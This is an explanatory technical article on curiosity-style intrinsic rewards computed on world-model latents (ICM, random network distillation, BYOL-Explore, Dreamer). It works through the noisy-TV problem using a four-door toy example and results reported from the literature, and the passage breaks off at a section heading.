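# Curiosity, information gain and empowerment computed on the latent states of world models

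## World models, latent states and rewards that come from inside the agent

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Usually a designer supplies the reward, such as points in a video game or the distance a simulated robot has walked. An intrinsic reward is one the agent computes from its own experience or its own model of its surroundings. Researchers use intrinsic rewards mostly to make agents explore. Many recent agents compute them on the internal states of a world model, a network trained to predict the results of the agent's actions.

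### The loop, and what happens without a task

At each time step $t$ the agent receives an observation $x_t$, such as a camera image, and updates an internal state. A rule known as the policy turns that state into an action $a_t$, and the environment responds with a new observation and a reward $r_t$. Learning means changing the policy so that it collects a larger return,

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

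where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a feel for the size of the effect: with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17.

An agent can rarely tell where it is from a single observation. In a maze, its camera shows only what lies ahead, and doors in many different corridors may look the same. Ideally, the agent would use a belief state, a probability distribution over the situations it could be in, given everything it has observed and done. Exact belief states require far too much computation outside small problems (*Reinforcement Learning* calls this "wildly intractable"), so the learned states described below serve as a substitute that requires less.

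Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, call a reward extrinsic when an outside party provides it for a specific task. Such rewards work well when they are frequent. They are rare in the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent moves between rooms and earns a reward only when it finds an object or reaches an exit. Random button-pressing almost never produces the long sequence of moves required, and without a reward the learning algorithm has no signal for how to change the policy. A designer can add intermediate rewards by hand, but that takes expertise and often goes wrong. In navigation it can even be circular, because correctly rewarding the agent for getting closer to the goal requires knowing the shortest path, which is the solution to the problem.

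Without any task reward, the policy has nothing to learn from. Latyshev and Panov (2023) point out in *Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that this holds even for an agent with a world model, because the model captures how the environment behaves but gives no reason to prefer one action over another. The agent could act at random and train its model on the resulting data, but that data would mostly come from around the starting point.

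An agent can use an intrinsic reward in two ways. It can maximise a weighted sum, $r = \alpha\, r^{\text{int}} + \beta\, r^{\text{ext}}$, which adds the intrinsic reward as a bonus to the task reward. This is simple, but Latyshev and Panov note that the best policy for the sum need not be the best policy for the task. The agent can also explore on intrinsic reward alone. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested this in 54 simulated environments, mostly Atari games, and used the game score only to evaluate the agents.

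### Three ways to measure information

Both the world model and most intrinsic rewards need a measure of uncertainty and a measure of how much one set of expectations differs from another. Information theory provides three measures for these purposes. Their unit is the bit when the logarithm has base 2. Much of the machine-learning literature uses natural logarithms, which give values in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

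Entropy is the uncertainty of a quantity $X$:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a fair eight-sided die has 3 bits.

Mutual information is the average amount by which learning $Y$ reduces the uncertainty about $X$:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

where $H(X \mid Y)$, the conditional entropy, is the uncertainty that remains. News that the eight-sided die came up odd leaves four equally likely faces, or 2 bits, so the news carries $3 - 2 = 1$ bit. If the two quantities are independent, the mutual information is zero.

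The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the distance of a distribution $q$ from a reference distribution $p$:

$$D_{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_x q(x) \log_2 \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

If the reference $p$ is a fair coin and the true coin $q$ lands heads nine times in ten, the divergence is 0.53 bits. Swapping the two coins changes it to 0.74 bits, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. The mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ equals the average KL divergence of the beliefs about $X$ after learning $Y$ from the beliefs before.

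### Inside a Dreamer-style world model

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) popularised the idea of learning a compressed model of the environment and training a controller inside it. The same year, *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced the recurrent state-space model as part of an agent named PlaNet. Most of the work on latent intrinsic rewards builds on this design, and PlaNet's successor, Dreamer, kept it through at least three generations.

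One time step of such a model runs as follows. An encoder network turns the image $x_t$ into a list of features $e_t$. Meanwhile a recurrent network, one that feeds its own previous output back in, updates a memory $h_t$ from the last memory, the last latent sample and the last action:

$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

The model uses the memory $h_t$ alone to produce the prior $p(z_t \mid h_t)$, a probability distribution over the next latent sample $z_t$. A second network then uses both $h_t$ and the new image's features $e_t$ to produce the posterior $q(z_t \mid h_t, e_t)$, the corrected estimate. The pair $s_t = (h_t, z_t)$ is the latent state. For example, if a robot is about to turn a corner, the prior might divide the probability between a wall and an open door. Once the camera shows a door, the posterior puts nearly all the probability on the door.

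The state combines a deterministic part and a random part because each does badly alone. A purely deterministic memory cannot represent several possible futures, so a planner can easily exploit the model's mistakes. Information is hard to carry over many steps if the state is purely random. In the PlaNet experiments, Hafner and colleagues found that good planning needed both parts.

Training has to make the latent state informative and predictable at once. A decoder network reconstructs the image from the latent state, which forces the state to hold information about the image, and smaller networks predict the task reward and whether the episode continues. KL terms then tie prior and posterior together. In the third Dreamer, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe, the loss at each step (leaving out the reward and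 continuation terms) is

$$-\log p(x_t \mid s_t) + \max\big(1, D_{KL}(\mathrm{sg}(q) \,\|\, p)\big) + 0.1 \max\big(1, D_{KL}(q \,\|\, \mathrm{sg}(p))\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{sg}$ stands for "stop gradient" and means that no gradient passes through the distribution in the brackets. The first KL term therefore moves the prior towards the posterior, which trains the model to predict. The second, with a tenth of the weight, moves the posterior towards the prior, which discourages the latent from holding unpredictable detail. The model could minimise both terms with a latent that never changes, which is perfectly predictable but contains no information about the image. The floor of 1 nat guards against this, because below that level the KL terms no longer affect training and only the reconstruction does.

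The policy trains on latent states, not images, starting from posterior states that the model has inferred from stored experience. At each step, the actor (the network that implements the policy) picks an action, the memory updates, and the model draws the next $z$ from the prior because there is no image to correct it. Repeating this for about 15 steps gives an imagined rollout. A reward predictor scores each imagined state, and a second network, the critic, estimates the return after the rollout ends so that the policy also accounts for later rewards. The actor then collects new experience in the real environment to add to the store, and the cycle repeats.

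*Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) reports that the first Dreamer reached an average score of 823 on 20 control tasks after 5 million environment steps, while the best agent without a world model reached 786 after 100 million. The third version handled more than 150 tasks with one configuration and was the first agent to collect diamonds in *Minecraft* from scratch without human data. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap) reports that Dreamer 4 learned to obtain diamonds from recorded data alone.

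But an inaccurate world model generates inaccurate rollouts. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) froze world models that agents had built by exploring, then trained task policies inside them for different lengths of time. In Craftax, a *Minecraft*-like game of gathering and crafting, the longest training made the policies markedly worse at adapting to the real game. The researchers' explanation is that the model simulated familiar situations accurately but represented the transitions needed for further progress poorly, so extra training committed the policy to the familiar situations.

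### Why compute the reward on latents

Replacing the predicted task reward in imagined rollouts with an intrinsic reward turns such an agent into an explorer. Keller and colleagues did this for 24 intrinsic rewards with a common interface. Each reward has its own small module, which takes the memory $h_t$ as input. The module trains on posterior states, which come from real experience, and then scores the states in imagined rollouts. Those scores train a separate exploration policy. Gradients from the module do not reach the world model, so the reward affects the world model only through the data that the exploration policy collects.

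One reason to compute these rewards on latent states is that it takes less computation. The agent can imagine a step without generating an image, so it can run thousands of rollouts in parallel. Skipping the decoder matters more than the length of the latent vector, which is not always much shorter than the image. In the larger configuration that Keller and colleagues used for Craftax, the latent state has 10,240 entries, while a 64-by-64 colour image has 12,288 values.

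Latent states can also leave out irrelevant detail. A reward for prediction error on raw pixels depends mostly on whatever fills the most pixels. Burda and colleagues found that this reward did badly in every environment where they compared feature spaces, and they suspect that small irrelevant details dominated the errors.

The reason most specific to world models is that the agent can plan ahead. In *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) point out that with an ordinary curiosity reward, the agent has to reach a place before it can measure how novel the place was. By the time the policy has learned to go back, the model may have learned the place, so it is no longer novel. Their agent, Plan2Explore, computes expected novelty on imagined latent states and heads for places it has not yet visited.

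Some latent rewards cannot be computed directly inside an imagined rollout, including the simplest one to build, which needs no extra network. *DREAMer-VXS* (2025), which describes a world model for automated guided vehicles, rewards the agent in proportion to $D_{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$, the divergence of the posterior from the prior. The policy is therefore trained to increase the same quantity that the training loss reduces. But computing the posterior requires a real observation, which an imagined rollout lacks, so the agent would need another network to predict the reward before it could plan for it.

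A drawback of computing the reward on latent states is that it depends on the encoder and how it was trained. If the latent leaves out some part of the world, the agent gets no reward for exploring that part. If the latent retains useless detail, the agent may be rewarded for seeking it out. And because the encoder keeps learning, the reward for an unchanged place can drift. Keller and colleagues tried three ways of training the latent, one with a decoder and two without, and no combination of reward and training method was best everywhere.

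### Two kinds of uncertainty, and a hall with four doors

A wide prior over $z_t$ can come from too little data (epistemic uncertainty) or from randomness in the world at that point (aleatoric uncertainty). More experience can remove only the epistemic part. An agent tossing a bent coin of unknown bias starts with both. After ten thousand tosses it knows that the coin lands heads 70% of the time, so almost no epistemic uncertainty remains, but the outcome of the next toss still has 0.88 bits of uncertainty.

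Sekar and colleagues write the split as an equation. Let $w$ stand for the unknown parameters of the best possible model, and $e_{t+1}$ for the features of the next image. Then

$$I(e_{t+1}; w \mid s_t, a_t) = H(e_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) - H(e_{t+1} \mid w, s_t, a_t)$$

The first term on the right is the total uncertainty about what comes next. The second is the aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain even if the agent knew the best model. The difference between them is the epistemic uncertainty. A single world model with a single prior estimates the total but cannot divide it into these two parts, which causes much of the trouble with curiosity rewards.

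A toy world makes the differences between rewards easy to calculate. An agent stands in a hall with four doors and opens one on each visit.

- Door K, for known, always shows the same picture, and the agent already knows it.
- Door U, for unseen, always shows one fixed picture out of 16, which the agent has not yet seen.
- Door T, for television, shows a fresh random picture out of 16 each time.
- Door P, for power, opens on four buttons, each of which always brings up its own picture.

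The uncertainty behind door U is epistemic, and a single look removes it. The uncertainty behind door T is aleatoric, which makes the door a small example of a "noisy TV", the field's name for any source of unlearnable randomness that keeps generating a curiosity reward.

Prediction error, which Schmidhuber proposed as a curiosity reward in 1991, rewards the agent for the distance between what its model predicted and what it then observed. Information gain rewards the agent for how much an observation changes its beliefs about the model's parameters, measured in bits. Learning progress rewards it for the reduction in the model's prediction error due to training, and *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) traces a version of this reward to a second Schmidhuber paper from 1991. Empowerment rewards the agent for control, measured as the largest number of bits that its choices can transmit to its own future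 state.

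## Prediction error as a reward, and the choice of feature space

Prediction error is the oldest of these rewards and the easiest to build. Jürgen Schmidhuber developed it in 1990 and 1991, in papers including *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*. In his design, two networks train together. A model learns to predict the results of the controller's actions, and the controller gets a reward when the model is wrong. Because the model learns from its mistakes, a situation that keeps recurring stops producing errors and therefore rewards, which creates boredom without a separate mechanism. *Remember to be Curious* (2026), a paper on exploring photorealistic indoor scenes, credits Schmidhuber with the first formulation of this kind.

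Most later agents compute the error on features of the observation. The agent takes action $a_t$, and a network $f$ predicts the feature vector of the next observation. The agent then sees $x_{t+1}$, an encoder $\phi$ turns it into its actual features, and the reward is the squared distance between the two:

$$r_t = \| f(x_t, a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \|^2$$

Afterwards $f$ trains on the same pair, which lowers the reward for the next visit. In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues treat this formula as a special case of surprisal, $-\log p(\phi(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t, a_t)$, which is large when the model gave a low probability to what happened. If the model predicts a Gaussian with fixed variance $\sigma^2$, the surprisal is the squared error divided by $2\sigma^2$ plus a constant, so both rewards rank events the same way.

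In the hall with four doors, suppose the agent remembers a picture after one look, and until then gives each of the 16 possible pictures a probability of 1/16. An unseen picture then has a surprisal of $-\log_2(1/16) = 4$ bits. If we write each picture as a list of fifteen 0s and a single 1, the best guess is 1/16 in every position, and its squared error is $(15/16)^2 + 15 \times (1/16)^2 \approx 0.94$.

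| Door | Reward at first | Reward afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| K (known) | 0 bits (squared error 0) | 0 |
| U (unseen) | 4 bits (0.94) | 0 |
| P (four buttons) | 4 bits (0.94) for each new button | 0 |

Once the agent has tried all four buttons, door P gives as little reward as door K, although it still offers a choice of four outcomes. A real network needs many updates to learn a picture, so the reward fades over many visits instead of one.

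These numbers depend on the encoder. Suppose it keeps only the main colour of each picture, and the 16 pictures fall evenly into four colours. The first look behind door U is then worth 2 bits. If all 16 pictures have the same colour, the look is worth nothing, and the agent has no reason to open the door. Doubling every feature also quadruples the squared error without changing how much information the agent has.

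Burda and colleagues therefore want features that are compact (easy to model, without irrelevant detail), sufficient (containing everything important) and stable (unchanged during training, so the reward does not drift with the encoder). None of the four feature spaces in their study clearly meets all three requirements. The table gives their ratings. One of the four comes from a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images into short vectors and reconstruct them.

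| Features | Compact | Sufficient | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | No | Yes | Yes |
| Variational autoencoder | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inverse dynamics | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Random | Maybe | Maybe | Yes |

### Pixels, and features that help to guess the action

With raw pixels, $\phi(x) = x$ and the encoder discards nothing. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) use tree leaves in a breeze to show the drawback of predicting pixels. No model can predict where each leaf will be, so the error stays high, even though the leaves don't affect the agent. Pathak and colleagues want features that capture only what the agent controls or what can affect it.

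Their solution, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), learns such features by guessing actions. An inverse model receives $\phi(x_t)$ and $\phi(x_{t+1})$ and guesses which action $a_t$ led from one to the other. A forward model receives $\phi(x_t)$ and $a_t$ and predicts $\hat\phi(x_{t+1})$. Writing $L_I$ for the error of the inverse model, the two train together on

$$(1-\beta)\, L_I + \frac{\beta}{2}\, \| \hat\phi(x_{t+1}) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \|^2$$

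with $\beta = 0.2$. The reward is the forward error times a constant, $r_t = \frac{\eta}{2} \| \hat\phi(x_{t+1}) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \|^2$.

The inverse model also prevents the encoder's features from collapsing. An encoder trained only on the forward error could map every image to the same vector, which would make prediction perfect and the reward zero everywhere. The inverse loss $L_I$ rules this out because the inverse model can't predict actions from identical vectors.

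Training does not push the encoder to keep anything that does not help predict the action. That removes the leaves, but it can also remove things that matter. For example, Pathak and colleagues want to keep a vehicle driven by someone else, because it can affect the agent. But the agent can usually infer that it has just turned left without information about the vehicle, so the encoder may discard it. Burda and colleagues raise the same concern, which is why their table gives only a "maybe" for sufficiency.

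Pathak and colleagues tested ICM in a nine-room maze in VizDoom, a research platform based on *Doom*, where the only task reward was for finding a vest. When the shortest route to the vest was 270 steps, the agent never found it without curiosity and always found it with ICM. When the route was 350 steps, an agent rewarded for errors in predicting pixels failed in every run, while ICM reached a perfect score in 66% of runs. That percentage is rough because each agent had only three runs.

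In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent trained only on ICM's reward got through more than 30% of the first level. It was stopped by a pit at the 38% mark, which takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross. The agent also showed an unhelpful form of Schmidhuber's boredom. Its policy covered an average distance of 319 on the third level without further training, but only 98 after further curiosity training on that level. Because the agent could not get past a difficult spot and everything before it was already familiar, it received almost no reward, and its policy slowly degenerated.

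### Random features and 54 environments

An encoder can also keep its random initial weights. Because it never trains, it cannot collapse or drift, but it may not capture what matters. Burda and colleagues included such random features in their large-scale study, which covered 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, two simulated robot tasks, a version of *Pong* with a curious agent on each side, and two 3D mazes.

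The researchers withheld the game score and also the signal that an episode had ended, which can reveal the task. In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, a reward of 1 for every step survived is enough to produce a high score. Without the signal, losing a life returned the agents to the start of the game. They learned to avoid dying because they could already predict the start well, so it gave them little reward.

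Curious agents outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games when they used inverse-dynamics features and in 70% when they used random features. In some games, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, they could do worse than random play. In *Breakout*, the pattern of remaining bricks becomes more complicated as the agent hits more of them, so a curious agent earns points as a by-product. The two curious *Pong* players rallied for so long that the emulator broke down. The *Mario* agent discovered 11 levels with 2,048 copies of the game running in parallel.

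The researchers suspect that curiosity works in these games partly because designers arrange them so that new things appear as the player makes progress. If so, the scores are weaker evidence that curiosity would work in environments that weren't designed to be interesting. In one of the mazes, though, the only task reward was at the goal, and agents with curiosity typically learned to reach it every time, while an agent without curiosity never reached it.

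During training, features learned through inverse dynamics had only a small advantage over random ones, doing better in 55% of the Atari games. The difference was clearer on new *Mario* levels. Earlier training helped both kinds of agent when the new level had the same daytime colours, but only the agent with inverse-dynamics features benefited when the colours changed to night. Burda and colleagues conclude that many popular test games may be visually simpler than people assumed.

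### Random network distillation: predicting the present

A second paper from an overlapping team, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), uses a random network in a different way. A target network $g$ with fixed random weights turns the current observation into a vector. A second network, $\hat g$, sees the same observation and learns to reproduce that vector. The reward is the remaining error:

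$$r_t = \| \hat g(x_t) - g(x_t) \|^2$$

"Distillation" means training one network to copy another. The formula for random network distillation (RND) includes no actions or later observations, so RND measures how unfamiliar an observation is, not how well the agent can predict the effects of its actions. If a familiar-looking room follows new rules, RND rewards the agent only once those rules produce an unfamiliar image.

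Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too little data, randomness in the target, a model that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and training that fails to find the best fit. Only the first is a good reason to explore. RND removes the second and third because its target is a deterministic function that the predictor can represent. To check that the remaining error tracks novelty, they trained a predictor on images of handwritten zeros mixed with varying numbers of another digit. Its error on new images of that digit fell as the number of training examples of the digit increased.

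On *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent with the RND bonus averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human. When the researchers kept everything else the same but had the network predict random features of the next observation, the score fell to 400, a failure caused by noise. But RND found no positive reward in *Pitfall!*, and in *Private Eye* it scored 8,666, well short of an earlier method's 15,806.

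Burda and colleagues conclude that RND handles short-term choices but not plans that coordinate decisions over long periods. Their example is the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, which has four keys and six doors. Each key works once and the last room is behind two doors, so the agent has to save keys by leaving two easier doors shut. Opening a door brings an immediate reward, so the agent saved enough keys only rarely and by accident.

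The fixed target network cannot adapt to the scale of its input, so without normalised observations its output may hardly vary from one image to the next. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists this dependence on good initialisation as one of two serious drawbacks. The other is that the predictor eventually generalises so well that the reward disappears, even for states the agent has rarely visited. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) samples the targets from a normal distribution to make the bonus more consistent. Its analysis assumes that the distributions for different states are independent, which, according to the paper, may not hold for similar states.

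### BYOL-Explore: features and predictor trained together

Guo, Thakoor and colleagues (2022), in *BYOL-Explore*, use one loss to train the features, the predictor and the exploration policy. A recurrent network summarises the history up to time $t$. From that summary and the actions that follow, the model predicts features for each of the next several steps. The targets come from a slow copy of the encoder, whose weights $\bar\theta$ follow those of the current encoder, $\theta$:

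$$\bar\theta \leftarrow 0.99\,\bar\theta + 0.01\,\theta$$

If $\hat y_{t,k}$ is the prediction for $k$ steps ahead and $y_{t+k}$ is the slow copy's output for the observation that arrives, the loss is

$$L_{t,k} = \left\| \frac{\hat y_{t,k}}{\|\hat y_{t,k}\|} - \mathrm{sg}\!\left(\frac{y_{t+k}}{\|y_{t+k}\|}\right) \right\|^2$$

Because both vectors are scaled to length 1, the encoder cannot change the reward just by producing larger numbers. When an observation arrives, the agent adds up the losses of all its earlier predictions of that observation. It divides the sum by a running standard deviation, subtracts a running average and sets negative results to zero, so it receives a reward only when the summed loss is above average.

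An encoder with a constant output would make this loss zero, and the formula allows one. Guo and colleagues offer an intuition for why training does not produce such an encoder. The slow copy starts random, so the current encoder first has to learn whatever helps predict random features of the future. That information gradually passes into the slow copy, which makes the targets more informative. The targets therefore drift slowly throughout training.

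Guo and colleagues tested BYOL-Explore on DM-HARD-8, eight tasks in a simulated 3D world where the agent has to handle objects in the right order to reach an apple. Earlier agents had needed human demonstrations to make significant progress. A single agent trained on all eight tasks at once, with the curiosity reward added to the task reward, did well on five and beat the human score on four. ICM and RND scored nothing on most of the tasks. On the ten hardest Atari exploration games, a version of BYOL-Explore trained on longer sequences beat the human score in all ten.

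In the most informative comparison, a fixed random encoder replaced the slow copy. Performance dropped sharply on both test sets, except on a task that mainly involved moving around, where the fixed version and RND both reached the maximum score. Guo and colleagues argue that random features encourage an agent to travel, while learned features also lead it to manipulate objects and use tools. That fits the large-scale study, where random features did well in visually simple games. They limit their conclusion to environments with "fairly deterministic dynamics".

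### The latent of a world model, used as it stands

An agent with a Dreamer-style world model already has learned features. Keller and colleagues include a reward they call Vanilla Curiosity, in which a small network predicts the next memory from the current memory and action:

$$r_t = \| f(h_t, a_t) - h_{t+1} \|$$

The curiosity module has no encoder of its own, and its gradients do not reach the world model, so training it cannot reduce prediction error by simplifying the latent states. Those states can collapse only if the world model's own losses allow it, and the image reconstruction loss discourages this.

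What the latent discards depends on those same losses. Reconstruction favours keeping anything visible, whether or not the agent can affect it, and $h_t$ drifts as the world model trains. Despite these problems, the simple version helped later learning more on average than a version of ICM that Keller and colleagues built on the same latent with an extra layer of inverse-dynamics features.

### A model that remembers the room

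In photorealistic 3D scenes, *Remember to be Curious* identifies another weakness of ICM, which better features do not fix. The forward model learns only through gradual weight updates over training and keeps no record of where the agent has been within an episode. The agent can therefore go round in a loop and be rewarded again for places it has already seen.

The remedy is a forward model that builds a 3D reconstruction of the scene as the agent moves. It uses Gaussian splatting, which represents the scene as many small, coloured, semi-transparent blobs. Before adding a new view, the model renders what the camera should see from that position. The rendered and actual images are then blurred and shrunk so that fine texture does not count as novelty, and the error is the average squared difference between them. The agent receives a reward of 0.5 if the error exceeds a threshold and a tiny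 penalty otherwise. This is close to the pixel reward that failed in the 2018 experiments, but here the model stores the scene and the images lack fine detail.

The agent also needs a memory, so its policy is a transformer that receives the episode's sequence of camera images. After training on 800 scanned buildings from the HM3D dataset with no other reward, it explored 100 new ones. After 256 steps it had seen 56.5% of the reachable surfaces, compared with 52.7% for the best competing agent, which built a map and also received depth measurements. By 1,024 steps the two were almost equal, at 74.9% and 74.6%. The best competing agent that used only colour images reached 68.9%.

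Removing the memory had a much larger effect. Agents with ICM's original forward model spun in place or got stuck against obstacles, even when they had the same transformer policy. With a reconstruction limited to the last 64 frames, agents wandered near the start. The method solves an easier problem than a general world model does, because it uses depth images and exact camera positions during training and assumes that nothing in the scene moves. The paper presents the reconstruction as a stand-in until learned video models can keep a scene consistent. One current model, LingBot-World, generated an entirely different view after a full turn on the spot.

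### Why the reward comes late

Prediction error is a retrospective reward, meaning the agent learns the reward for a step only after taking it. The network $f$ outputs one vector without an estimate of its error, which is why Latyshev and Panov describe the reward as needing constant access to the real state.

An agent that predicts several steps ahead also needs a rule for which step receives the reward. *World Discovery Models* (Azar, Piot et al., 2019) assigns it to the step just before the predicted observation arrives, rather than the step at which the agent made the prediction. This is because the error also depends on actions the agent chooses after making the prediction, while standard reinforcement learning assumes that a reward depends only on the current state and action. BYOL-Explore also assigns the reward to the step just before the observation.

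Because the reward fades as the model learns, the policy must learn from it quickly. In the RND experiments, Burda and colleagues ran more copies of the game in parallel while keeping the predictor's rate of learning the same. This gave the policy more experience to learn from before the reward disappeared, and scores rose.

A world model only partly avoids the delay. In an imagined rollout, Vanilla Curiosity gives a high reward where the small network's prediction differs from the next memory that the world model generates. If both make the same mistake about what is behind a door, the imagined reward is low, and only a real visit can expose the error. RND needs no outcome, so the agent can compute it directly on an imagined latent, provided the world model has imagined the right kind of place. With the original reward, the 4 bits behind door U arrive when the agent opens the door, and by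 then there is nothing left to learn there.

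## The noisy-TV problem

In the hall with four doors, prediction error soon stops rewarding an agent for opening doors K, U and P. Door T shows a new random picture on every visit, so the reward for opening it never fades, even though the agent learns nothing there.

### Error that training cannot remove

Suppose the features of the next observation are

$$y = \mu(x_t, a_t) + \varepsilon$$

where $\mu$ is the part that the situation and the action determine, and $\varepsilon$ is noise with an average of zero that nothing the agent has seen helps to predict. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, define the problem with a sum of this kind. The model commits to its prediction $f$ before the noise arrives, so the squared error is

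$$\|y - f\|^2 = \|\mu - f\|^2 + 2(\mu - f)\cdot\varepsilon + \|\varepsilon\|^2$$

Averaging over the noise removes the middle term, because $\varepsilon$ averages zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|y - f\|^2 = \|\mu - f\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|\varepsilon\|^2$$

Training can push the model's own error, $\|\mu - f\|^2$, towards zero. The other term, the variance of the noise, does not contain $f$, so training cannot change it.

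Surprisal splits in the same way. If $p$ is the true distribution of outcomes and $q$ is the model's, the expected surprisal is

$$-\sum_y p(y) \log_2 q(y) = D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) + H(p)$$

The divergence disappears once the model matches the world, but the entropy $H(p)$ remains. *Reinforcement Learning* notes that a reward for the divergence alone would fade even in unpredictable places. This reward is difficult to compute because the agent does not know $H(p)$, although some methods estimate the noise and subtract it.

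On door T, a model that gives each of the 16 pictures a probability of 1/16 is already perfect. Its divergence is zero from the first visit, but its surprisal is 4 bits on every visit. Its squared error stays at 0.94, all of which is variance. Over 100 visits, door T yields 400 bits of surprisal, while doors U and P together can yield at most 20.

Better learning does not solve the problem, because noise makes up a growing share of the remaining reward as the model improves everywhere else. In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues point out that even with a perfect model, the expected reward equals the entropy of the transition, so the agent will seek out the most random transitions. If a fifth door showed one of 256 random pictures, it would yield 8 bits of reward per visit, and the agent would abandon door T for it.

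### From a warning in 1991 to a television in a maze

Schmidhuber described the problem in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), soon after he proposed prediction error as a reward. He wrote that in a non-deterministic environment, the controller will focus on whatever is inherently unpredictable and keep collecting reward, even though the model can't be expected to improve. He proposed rewarding the model's improvement instead. His *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007) includes an example of an agent in front of a screen full of white noise. Researchers now usually credit the name "noisy TV" to Burda and colleagues, who were already calling it a common thought experiment in 2018.

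Their Atari agents had shown no sign of the problem, so they tested for it by putting a television in a maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, do nothing, or switch the television to a random channel. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal, plus a curiosity reward computed on either inverse-dynamics features or random features. The researchers did not test pixels or the variational autoencoder with the television.

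The television drastically slowed learning with both kinds of features, but with enough training some agents came to reach the goal consistently. These agents also had a task reward, which gave them a reason to leave the television that an agent driven by curiosity alone would lack. The evidence is thin because Burda and colleagues report it as learning curves, each averaged over three runs.

In *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) describe a "couch potato", an imaginary agent that is looking for a valuable goal in a maze but holds a remote control that brings up a random image with each press. They also found the problem in DMLab, a platform of simulated 3D mazes, without adding a television. An agent with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) learned to fire its weapon, one of the standard actions, until it ran out of ammunition, because each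 shot changed the picture in a way the model predicted badly. With no task reward, the ICM agent scored 72 on a measure of the area covered, while an agent without curiosity scored 191.

### Where the noise comes from

A television may change its picture all the time, whatever the agent does, or only when the agent presses a button. Hou and colleagues call these cases state noise and action-triggered noise. *CIG* (2026), a paper on a newer exploration reward, describes the second case as one where the agent fully controls when the picture changes but has no control over what appears. In one of the paper's test environments, a simulated four-legged robot can keep triggering new wall colours without moving through the maze. Action-triggered noise is more dangerous for an explorer because the agent can produce reward at every step without going anywhere.

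Noise can also enter through the model's input, and this can affect even random network distillation (RND), which does not predict what happens next. On door T, its predictor has only 16 pictures to learn. The agent sees all of them after about 54 visits on average, and with enough training the reward fades. Static, however, almost never repeats. In the grid world of *Curiosity-Critic*, each visit to a noisy cell produced a new random vector of on-off pixels. When RND received that vector as input, every visit looked new, and RND failed in the same way as plain prediction error.

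*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much time an RND agent can lose like this. The maze has four rooms on an 11-by-11 floor, with the start and the goal in opposite corners. In one of the other two rooms, an extra coordinate takes a new random value between 0 and 11 at every step. The paper compared an agent trained on RND plus a reward at the goal with a goal-conditioned agent, which has no novelty reward and heads for states whose learned representation resembles the goal's.

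The RND agent spent roughly two to four times as long in the noisy room, even after it had found the goal. To measure coverage, the researchers divided the maze into cells and counted different values of the random coordinate as different cells. After 300,000 steps, the RND agent had visited 91% of the cells and the goal-conditioned agent 36%. Without the noise, the figures were 82% and 90%. Noise had a much smaller effect on task success, lowering the RND agent's rate by about 11%, from 90%, and the goal-conditioned agent's by about 8%, from 98%. However, the goal-conditioned agent needs a goal before it can start, so it is not a corrected form of curiosity.

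In a Dreamer-style world model, the latent sample $z_t$ feeds into the next memory and may contain the random picture now on the screen. Vanilla Curiosity has to predict that memory without $z_t$, so whatever the memory takes from the random part of $z_t$ is unpredictable and generates reward at every step. This also happens in imagined rollouts, where the model draws $z_t$ at random from the prior, so the agent can learn to plan to visit the television.

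A predictable sequence can look like noise to a model that lacks the memory or capacity to learn it. Suppose door T showed its 16 pictures in a fixed order. The surprisal would stay at 4 bits for a model without memory, but a model that remembered the last picture could learn the order, and its surprisal would fall to zero. If a model's inputs contain the pattern but the model is too weak to learn it, the remaining error comes from the $\|\mu - f\|^2$ term in the decomposition, not the variance. Burda and colleagues warn that such cases can trap an agent exactly as true randomness does, and the size of the error does not show which cause is responsible.

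Savinov and colleagues may have encountered apparent noise when they removed the firing action. The ICM agent still covered less area than the agent without curiosity (87 against 217), and it tended to get stuck near walls with varied textures. They guess that a small movement changes the view most when the agent is close to a wall, which makes the next image hard to predict.

### Why inverse-dynamics features miss the remote control

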